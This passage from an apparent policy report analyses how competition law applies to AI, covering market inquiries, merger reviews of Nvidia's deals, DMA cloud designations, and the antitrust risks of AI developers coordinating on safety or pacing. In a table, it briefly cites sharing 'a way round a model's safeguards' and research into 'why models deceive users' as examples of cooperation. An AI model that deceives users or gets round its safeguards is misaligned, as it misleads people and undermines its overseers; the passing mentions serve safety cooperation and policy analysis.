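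The government's proposed single review would help somewhat, but Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* questions whether the CMA could deliver a remedy as large as Open Banking on the shorter timetable. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) made the opposite complaint, telling the government that most current cases are market studies, so a 24-month limit would leave more companies in uncertainty for longer. Both objections could prove right for AI, because small cases could take a long time while the most important ones get too little.

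Supporters of inquiries can reply that chips and cloud change far more slowly than models. The three largest cloud companies have kept a steady combined share, and few of their customers switch. Chips take years to design, and chip factories take years to build. An order on compute could therefore still be relevant after 46 months, but it would have to avoid relying on the details of particular contracts, since companies can rewrite them, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2026.

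The model layer may also change more slowly than the rankings suggest. A new model can take the lead in a week, but customers take longer to switch. In figures that Besanson uses, Anthropic's share of business use of models through APIs rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32%. That took much longer than four months but less than 46 months, so an authority might have time to study the business market, but not to reach an order before it changed.

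### What an authority in London, Pretoria or Berlin could enforce

Remedies from a UK inquiry could apply to frontier developers even though most are American or Chinese. The Enterprise Act lets an order cover conduct abroad by a company that does business in the UK. In a merger case, the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, although both companies were American, and Meta agreed in 2022.

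The CMA could most easily enforce orders about UK customers and UK data centres, such as those on fees, contract terms, notice periods and service quality. It has less power over commitments that companies make elsewhere. Microsoft voluntarily extended to the UK the commitments it gave the EU on its Teams software, but the CMA notes that it cannot enforce them. An order on chip supply would be even harder to enforce, because Nvidia decides in California which customers get its chips, the chips are made in Taiwan, and the UK accounts for a small part of its sales.

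South Africa's practice of extending foreign remedies to its own market is one way around this problem. It works for a setting, a contract term or a publisher's right to refuse, because the company has already paid to develop it. But it only works if a larger authority has already tried the remedy.

Germany has more economic weight, and the Bundeskartellamt could meet its three-year rule more easily for cloud or chips than for models. It could order Google or Amazon to separate a German data centre from the rest of its business, but it would struggle to make an American company sell its main AI laboratory if the United States government objected.

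Companies can also respond to regulation by withdrawing a service. In August 2023 Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada after Parliament passed a law requiring payments to publishers. That same year, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored the service once it had made changes. Google stayed in South Africa and negotiated. Each company weighed the cost of complying against the value of the market, and had to consider whether other countries would copy the rule.

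A company can also withdraw in less visible ways, such as releasing new models later in one country or leaving out the feature that the order covers. Local customers would have fewer suppliers than before the inquiry, and the remaining developers would face less competition. An authority could reduce this risk by choosing remedies that cost little to apply in one country, or by acting together with authorities in larger markets.

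Of the possible remedies, an order to publish a model's weights is the most likely to make a developer leave the UK. A company can lower its fees for British customers alone, but once it publishes weights in Britain, anyone in the world can copy them. The developer would lose exclusive control of the model worldwide if it complied, but only its British sales if it left.

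## Would another competition instrument do better?

Competition authorities have three other instruments against market power in AI. They can review mergers, prosecute companies that break competition law and, in the EU and the UK, apply standing rules to large digital companies that they designate. The table compares these instruments with a UK market investigation.

| | Market inquiry | Merger control | Prosecution | Standing digital rules |
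|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must show | Harm to competition, without any fault | That a deal is likely to weaken competition | A breach of the law | That a firm meets the test for designation |
| Speed | Up to 46 months | Weeks to about a year | Often five years or more, though interim orders can come within months | About a year to designate a firm, then time to comply |
| Breadth | Every firm in the market | The firms in one deal | Usually one firm | Designated firms only |
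| Strongest remedy | Sale of a business | A ban on the deal | Sale of a business, though EU law prefers orders on conduct | Fines, and a sale in serious cases |
| Later changes | Possible if circumstances change | Difficult once the deal is cleared | Need a new case or the court's approval | The regulator can adjust duties, but the EU needs new legislation to add a type of service |

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

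Merger control lets an authority act before any harm occurs. Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face in September 2026 (Euronews, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, 2026) and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials are asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

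Developers use Hugging Face to find and download open models. If Nvidia owned the site, it could make the tools there work best with its own chips, so that developers who chose a free model would end up buying Nvidia's chips to run it. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and supportive of other companies' chips and clouds. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate, warning that Europe could replace its dependence on a few model developers with dependence on one chip supplier, as Bologa reports. Nvidia's promise, made in a press release, is not binding, but an authority could make it a condition of approving the deal and penalise Nvidia for breaking it.

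American law requires companies to report deals above a certain value to regulators, so the $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face qualifies. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court to block it. The EU's thresholds depend on turnover, and Hugging Face earns too little to meet them. The Commission has another way to review such deals, but Nvidia is challenging it in court.

### The Run:ai case

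Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows a national authority to ask the Commission to review a deal that falls below the EU's thresholds. The Commission used to accept such requests even from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ended that practice on 3 September 2024 in a case about Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company. National authorities then withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection, and the Commission dropped the matter.

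Italy's competition authority can "call in" some deals below its normal thresholds. It called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers get more work out of AI chips. Verdict reported a price of $700 million, and the Commission's statement on the case described Run:ai's revenues as negligible. On 31 October 2024 the Commission accepted Italy's request to review the deal, and it approved the deal without conditions that December.

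Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission misread Article 22 and breached the Illumina judgment, according to the case summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that this was the first referral request the Commission had accepted since that judgment, so the result will affect many later deals. At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the review an "unlawful attempt" to extend the Commission's powers without legislation (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why the company had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*).

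The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could no longer rely on call-in powers like Italy's to review the purchase of Hugging Face. But Germany and Austria have thresholds based on the price of a deal, so if Hugging Face does enough business in those countries, they might be able to review the purchase under their ordinary rules or refer it to the Commission. The CMA could probably review it too. Since January 2025 it has been able to examine a purchase by a firm with a large UK turnover and at least a third of a UK market, provided the target has some link to the UK.

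Even if Nvidia loses, call-in powers have drawbacks. They differ between countries, so a cautious company might notify several authorities of the same deal, which is expensive for the company and the authorities. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition* reports a warning that review could become fragmented and unpredictable.

A merger review also gives an authority only one good chance to get the answer right. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* argued that Run:ai would help Nvidia reinforce its dominance. American authorities can reopen old deals, and the Justice Department is currently asking about Run:ai, but such cases are hard to win. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It lost in November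 2025, when a judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

### How the reviews of AI partnerships ended

In most of the UK cases on AI partnerships, the CMA never assessed harm because the partnership did not count as a merger that it could review. Unconditional clearances therefore do not prove that the partnerships are harmless.

| Partnership | UK decision | Reason |
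|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger in law, but unlikely to weaken competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
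| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not gained control since |

Inflection is the only one of the five that the CMA cleared after judging its effect on competition. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company, and the CMA still treated this as a merger. An unusual structure therefore does not always exempt a deal from merger review. Nvidia used a similar structure in its $20 billion agreement with the chip start-up Groq, licensing the technology and hiring the top executives. The Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review.

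Merger control also cannot address a market position that a company built without acquisitions. Nvidia's lead in AI chips comes mostly from its own products and software, so blocking the Hugging Face deal would not change that lead.

### Prosecuting a breach

An authority that suspects a company of abusing its market power can prosecute without waiting for a deal. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chip companies and now sells its own chips for data centres. The concern resembles the one about Microsoft's software licences in the UK cloud inquiry, because Arm's customers need designs from a company that competes with them.

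The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and covers its acquisitions, its stakes in other firms and its sales methods. Officials are asking whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Bao (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn. Competition lawyers call this tying. When chips are scarce, a customer may accept worse networking equipment to get more chips, and the maker of the better equipment loses the sale. The department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

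If the suspicion about Nvidia proved correct, prosecution would suit the case better than an inquiry. Only one company would be responsible, the law already forbids the conduct, and a fine or a claim for damages would discourage others from copying it. An inquiry could ban the practice in future but could not punish Nvidia for it.

The weakness of prosecution is that it is slow. French investigators reportedly searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 the French authority said its case was almost complete (Stanciuc 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The EU's case against Intel, another chipmaker, has taken much longer. Intel paid computer makers to cancel or delay machines that contained processors from its rival AMD. According to LexBlog, the Commission began investigating in 2004 and fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009,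 17 months after the conduct had ended. Years of appeals followed, and in December 2025 the General Court cut a later version of the fine from €376 million to €237 million. Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* puts the whole dispute at more than 25 years.

Appeals do not always delay the remedy. In 2018 the European Commission gave Google 90 days to change its Android licences, and that deadline applied even though Google appealed. The Court of Justice did not give its ruling upholding a €4.1 billion fine in the case until July 2026, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*.

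An authority can also impose interim measures, which are temporary orders made during an investigation. The Commission issued its order on rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp about six months after opening the case. Malloch and colleagues point out that this was only the second time since 2004 that it had used the power. The Commission must show an apparent breach and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, so the power suits a sudden refusal of access better than a market that has slowly become concentrated.

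### Sharing Google's search data, by lawsuit and by regulation

American and European authorities have both tried to make Google share its search data, the Americans by suing and the Europeans by regulating, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The Justice Department sued in October 2020 over the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered it to share parts of its search index and some data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for the Gemini assistant, but refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026.

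In Europe, the DMA has required Google to share search data since March 2024, and the Commission did not have to prove that Google had broken any law. But Google and the Commission disagreed about what the duty meant in practice. The Commission settled the details only in July 2026, and Google has until January 2027 to begin. The European route will have taken just over six years from the Commission's proposal of the DMA in December 2020 to the sharing of data, while the American lawsuit took almost five years to reach an order. Regulation may be much faster next time because the law and the technical terms already exist.

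The European Commission and the CMA disagree about when to use their digital rules instead of abuse of dominance cases. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said parts of the case could have worked under the DMA, but that an abuse of dominance case was "much more effective" because it was more "holistic". The CMA also used the word "holistic" when it closed its abuse cases on Google's and Apple's app stores, because it could deal with the same concerns under the SMS regime. The CMA can write new rules for each designated firm, while the Commission has to bring an abuse of dominance case when the conduct matches none of the DMA's fixed duties.

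### The EU designates two clouds

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services, the first cloud designations under the DMA. It opened the investigations on 18 November 2025 and announced its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Both companies have six months to comply, so binding duties will apply less than 19 months after the investigations opened. The UK's cloud case has taken longer and has not yet produced any binding rule.

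AWS and Azure had previously fallen outside the DMA because it normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that cloud companies sell mostly through business contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission used its power to designate a firm below the thresholds. It found that AWS and Azure had held leading positions for nearly two decades and that proprietary features made it hard for businesses to leave. It added that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing both problems.

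The DMA's duties fit cloud computing only loosely. A gatekeeper must not restrict users from switching between software services that they reach through its platform, and it must let them move their data continuously and in real time. Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud in mind. For example, the duty to offer businesses fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. An AI developer that cannot rent enough chips from AWS would struggle to find a DMA duty that helps it. Google, the third-largest cloud provider, has no DMA duties for its cloud services.

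In a third investigation, still open, the Commission is assessing whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing, and it could update the DMA's duties as a result. Like a market inquiry, the investigation examines a sector without accusing any firm of wrongdoing, but its purpose is to test whether the law is adequate.

### Could the EU designate an AI assistant or a model?

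AI assistants are easier to bring under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers virtual assistants. It defines these as software that handles requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Legislators had Siri and Alexa in mind, but a chatbot that books a table or buys a train ticket seems to meet the definition. In its first review of the DMA, published in April 2026, the European Commission found no need to amend the law and left open the possibility of designating AI services as virtual assistants.

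The company would also need an entrenched position, which the DMA normally presumes after three years above the user thresholds. Three years is a long time in this market, but the Commission can also designate a firm whose position will foreseeably become entrenched in the near future, and apply some of the duties to it. This makes the EU's test more forward-looking than Germany's section 32f, under which the problem must already have lasted three years.

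The DMA is harder to apply to models sold to other businesses. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, its users might gain the right to take their conversation history to a competitor, but a start-up that pays OpenAI for model access would get no guarantee of equal speed or reliability. To cover models themselves, the EU would need a new category. The Commission would first investigate, with a target of 18 months, and Parliament and the member states would then have to pass an amendment. If that took as long as the original DMA, about 23 months from proposal to entry into force, the new category would exist after about 41 months, and the Commission would still have to designate companies under it. By comparison, the longest UK inquiry takes 46 months and can end in an order.

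### What is left for an inquiry

The case for an inquiry is strongest when several companies together cause a problem and none of them is dominant. Suppose three cloud companies each rent out 30% of the AI chips available to outside developers, and each ties up four-fifths of its sales in five-year contracts. Each company's contracts cover only 24% of the market, but the three companies' contracts together cover 72%, so a new provider can compete for only 28%. There is no merger to review, and an abuse case against any of the three would probably fail because the Commission, in its guidance, considers dominance unlikely below a 40% share.

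Prosecutors could respond to this example by relying on the Delimitis judgment of 1991, on beer contracts in German bars. The Court of Justice held that an agreement can be unlawful if many similar agreements together close a market and this one contributes significantly. But an authority would have to assess each supplier's contribution, and usually the offending contracts just become unenforceable. An inquiry could shorten every company's contracts on the same day, and also require the companies to publish prices or give notice before withdrawing a service.

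EU regulators could designate all three companies under the Digital Markets Act, but the Act imposes no duty on contract length. The UK's strategic market status regime could impose one, but only on companies that each passed its test of entrenched power, so a smaller cloud company could keep the same contracts.

An inquiry would be the wrong choice for most of the disputes now in progress, though. If Nvidia does trade scarce chips for orders of other equipment, an authority should prosecute, and a sudden loss of access calls for interim measures. An inquiry is also too slow to stop a deal that is about to close. If the CMA opened a market study in December 2026 and every stage took the maximum time allowed, the process would end in October 2030, more than three years after Nvidia expects to own Hugging Face.

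Authorities can use more than one instrument at once. France's competition authority published a general opinion on generative AI in June 2024 while it was investigating Nvidia, and it has since studied AI agents without closing that case. A binding inquiry could run alongside a prosecution in the same way, provided the authority had enough staff for both. An inquiry would be most useful for long-term compute contracts and other practices that several suppliers share. Before opening one, an authority would need evidence that those contracts keep developers out, and the FTC's report on cloud partnerships shows that much of that evidence is in confidential documents.

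## Can AI developers cooperate on safety under competition law?

Competing AI developers can lawfully do much of their safety work together, such as warning one another about incidents or testing each other's models. A joint decision to slow down is far riskier, because the ban on agreements between rivals applies whatever their motive. The heads of the leading American developers publicly backed slower progress on 12 September 2026, and four of their customers sued under competition law six days later.

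### How US law judges an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are automatically, or "per se", illegal. Rivals who fix prices, limit output or divide up customers break the law even if their agreement did no measurable harm, and the individuals responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the effects of each one. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

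Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss. If an agreement cost subscribers $50 million, the defendants would owe $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant.

Safety is a weak defence because of a 1978 US Supreme Court ruling, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

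Developers who say that rivalry makes them release models too early are making an argument similar to the engineers'. But the ruling does not stop companies from working together to make products safer. The Court accepted that professional rules can promote competition, and it left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Joint testing that exposes dangerous flaws is therefore easier to defend than a joint promise to hold products back.

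### From incident reports to pacing agreements

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the main forms cooperation could take, from shared incident reports to an agreed pause. The legal risk rises as companies move from exchanging technical facts to deciding together what each will sell and when.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Likely treatment in the US | What adds to the risk |
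|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and vulnerability reports | Telling rivals about a way round a model's safeguards | Weighing of effects, usually low risk | Details of prices, customers or release dates |
| Joint research | Pooling compute to study why models deceive users | Weighing of effects, as a statute requires | Limits on each member's separate research |
| Common tests and standards | One agreed test for help with cyberattacks | Weighing of effects | A test that shuts out a rival's kind of product |
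| Common conditions for release | No release until a model passes the agreed test | Unsettled | Binding promises, vague conditions |
| Pacing agreement | Every member slows training for six months | Possibly an automatic ban | Broad limits with no end date |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since such information is usually technical. Reports of AI incidents are usually technical too. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. An antitrust risk would arise if a developer reported a flaw and also said it was postponing its next model by three months, because its rivals could then relax their own schedules.

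Congress has encouraged joint research since 1984. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the effects of a research venture instead of condemning it automatically. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing owes successful plaintiffs only their actual loss, instead of three times as much. The Act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the venture does not need.

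Shared tests have a clear safety purpose, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. But companies have misused safety standards before. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. The proposal to allow them lost by four votes. A plastic pipe maker sued one of the steel companies, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel company in 1988. An AI standard could harm competition in a similar way if only the richest developers could afford the test, or if the rules excluded open-weight models for no good safety reason.

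Agreements on release conditions are harder to classify because they restrict when a company may sell. Developers could reduce their legal risk by letting an independent body write the test and then each deciding separately whether to follow it. If each developer publishes its own threshold and is free to change it, there may be no agreement for section 1 to ban.

An agreement among AI developers to slow their work has a discouraging precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to delay cleaner technology. The companies had presented their joint work on exhaust pollution as a public service. They settled that year, so no court decided whether a pact to slow innovation is automatically illegal. A court might treat a pause in AI training as an automatically illegal limit on output, or might find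 the pause so unusual that the court would have to weigh its effects. Even if the court weighed the effects, developers could not rely on the argument that competition is dangerous. A pause that begins when a model fails a specific test, and ends once the developer has fixed the flaw, would be easier to defend than a general slowdown.

### The exemptions in the EU and the UK

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the EU's main treaty exempts those that meet four conditions:

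- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It leaves competition alive in a substantial part of the market.

The UK's Competition Act 1998 has essentially the same exemption. Companies judge for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if an authority challenges them.

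This gives safety more room than American law does, because an authority can accept a loss of competition in return for a larger benefit. Developers that agreed to a six-month pause would still need evidence that it made models safer and that customers would gain more from the added safety than they lost by waiting. They would also have to explain why separate pauses would not work. The last condition, that some competition remain, would be difficult to meet if all the leading developers stopped at once, although they could still compete on price with their existing models.

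Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement's benefits to society count in its favour if the buyers in the market largely belong to the group that benefits. People who buy AI services would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, so developers could make this argument, but they would have to show that their agreement lowers the risk. The CMA goes further for agreements on climate change, where it counts benefits to all UK consumers, but it has not extended that approach to AI.

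A 2023 EU regulation exempts a class of joint research agreements from the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements. If the partners compete, the exemption applies only while their combined market share is 25% or less, which could exclude the leading developers if the market is defined narrowly. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities.

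In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the three companies' cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, is only partly right that developers in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. The European Commission can give companies informal guidance on new questions, as it did in two letters in July 2025, but such a letter is not an exemption. British ministers can exclude agreements from the UK ban on anticompetitive agreements for compelling reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate supplies during the pandemic.

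### The argument that legal fear deters useful cooperation

Felstead, a lawyer and fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that developers face a collective action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion if both spent three extra months on testing. If only one did, it would earn $5 billion and its rival $12 billion. If both rushed, accidents and lost trust would leave each with $7 billion. Whatever the other does, each earns more by rushing, so both rush and each earns $7 billion instead of $10 billion.

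An agreement would let AI developers escape a race in which each is tempted to cut back on safety, but a price cartel solves the same kind of problem for its members. Two companies earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The law bans them from agreeing on prices because the extra profit comes from their customers. Safety cooperation is worth protecting only if people outside the companies also benefit, so the developers' wish to escape the race is not enough evidence for a court or agency.

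Felstead mainly argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even when the cooperation would be lawful. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to publish guidance on permissible safety coordination. At the end of that year the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in place since 2000. Felstead recommends that Congress pass a law modelled on those that already protect information sharing and joint research, or that the agencies issue guidance using their existing tools.

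There is little evidence that fear of competition law has blocked useful work. Developers had already begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum and testing each other's models. But these are low-risk forms of cooperation, so they are weak evidence of whether developers have avoided agreements on release conditions or pauses. Felstead favours direct dealings between developers because they allow binding commitments and closer technical work than an industry body does. However, direct dealings could also make it easiest for rivals to exchange commercial secrets.

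### Routes that already exist

Existing law already allows more joint safety work than the arguments about a waiver imply, according to Evan Miller of the law firm V&E (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Four established routes protect this work to different degrees.

| Route | What it gives developers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department, or advisory opinion from the FTC | A statement of whether the agency would object to a plan | Suits by customers, states and foreign authorities |
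| Notified research venture | Weighing of effects, and single damages | Liability for any real harm to competition |
| Standards body | The same limits for the body itself | The companies that take part remain exposed |
| Agreement sponsored by the government | A defence in court, including against private suits | Needs a decision by the president and close official supervision |

US competition agencies can review proposed cooperation quickly. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests involving public health within seven days. In a letter that July, the Justice Department told Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about factories for antibody treatments. AI developers could request a similar letter for a joint test or an incident-reporting scheme.

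Government direction offers the strongest legal protection for riskier agreements. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence if somebody sues. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The US government used section 708 for medical supplies in 2020.

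Only Congress, or a procedure that Congress has created, can lift the ban on anticompetitive agreements, so informal approval from officials is not enough. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for propping up petrol prices, although they argued that officials had known of their scheme.

### The September call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that urged developers to slow down together and called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). He wrote that the US government could mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them with a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press'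 *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to start working on public confidence. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

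On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace their work (Stanciuc (2026), *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). But Law360 reported that the EU's antitrust chief argued the same month that competition between AI companies reduces risk. The two positions conflict if the developers set the pace themselves, but not if a public authority does.

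### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

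They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason not to ask publicly whether safety cooperation is legal.

It helps the plaintiffs that rivals can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, because knowingly joining a common plan can be enough. But companies that act alike, each for its own reasons, have not made an agreement. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts in their complaint that make an agreement plausible. Executives can endorse a slower pace without accepting particular limits or dates. Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence because it shows that the companies were in contact,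 but their weeks of joint work could have concerned tests or incident reports.

The plaintiffs would also have to prove a loss, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged pact. If the case gets past the early motions, they can demand the companies' internal messages, which would show what the developers discussed.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which American law allows rivals to do together.

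The court had not certified a class by 3 October, so subscribers had nothing to claim (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The case was still at the complaint stage, and no judge had ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

### Washington's answer

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was the first senior American enforcer to respond, saying on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He reasoned that regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

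AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver, and the charge is easier to believe because the later request was broader. President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation.

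On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

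Each company can carry out these promises alone, and several were already doing so in some form, so the accord's main steps carry little antitrust risk. They also do little to solve the collective action problem, since none commits a company to wait for its rivals. The president's signature does not protect a later pacing agreement from antitrust challenge, because Congress did not enact the accord. The accord mentions only that the steps could become law over time.

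A day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model. A company that makes such a decision independently does not break section 1, even if its rivals later do the same.

### Exemption, guidance or neither?

Amodei's case for an exemption is strongest for agreements to slow development. An agency letter cannot stop customers from suing, as the plaintiffs in Buist did, and the engineers' ruling makes a slowdown hard to defend on safety grounds. If developers can reduce a serious danger only by waiting together, they need Congress or a government-sponsored agreement to protect them.

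The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) does not name the experts or say how many there were, so it is better evidence of the range of expert views than of how common each view is. Several suggested review letters, and one stressed that the agencies must answer promptly. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. That expert also doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' ruling. If that doubt is correct, guidance could clarify which kinds of cooperation are lawful but could not make a pacing agreement legal.

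Altman and Miller think existing law leaves enough room to begin cooperating on safety. One of the Chamber's experts agreed and suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns, but acknowledged that legal fears might still deter some useful work. Their view is convincing for cooperation on tests, research and incident reports, but much weaker for a joint slowdown, which Altman's statement did not specifically address.

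Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), though they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion has some basis, since companies in the steel pipe and carmaker cases used a public purpose to hold back a rival or a technology. Those cases don't prove bad faith here, because a developer that fears its own products would ask for permission to slow down, as would one that wants less competition.

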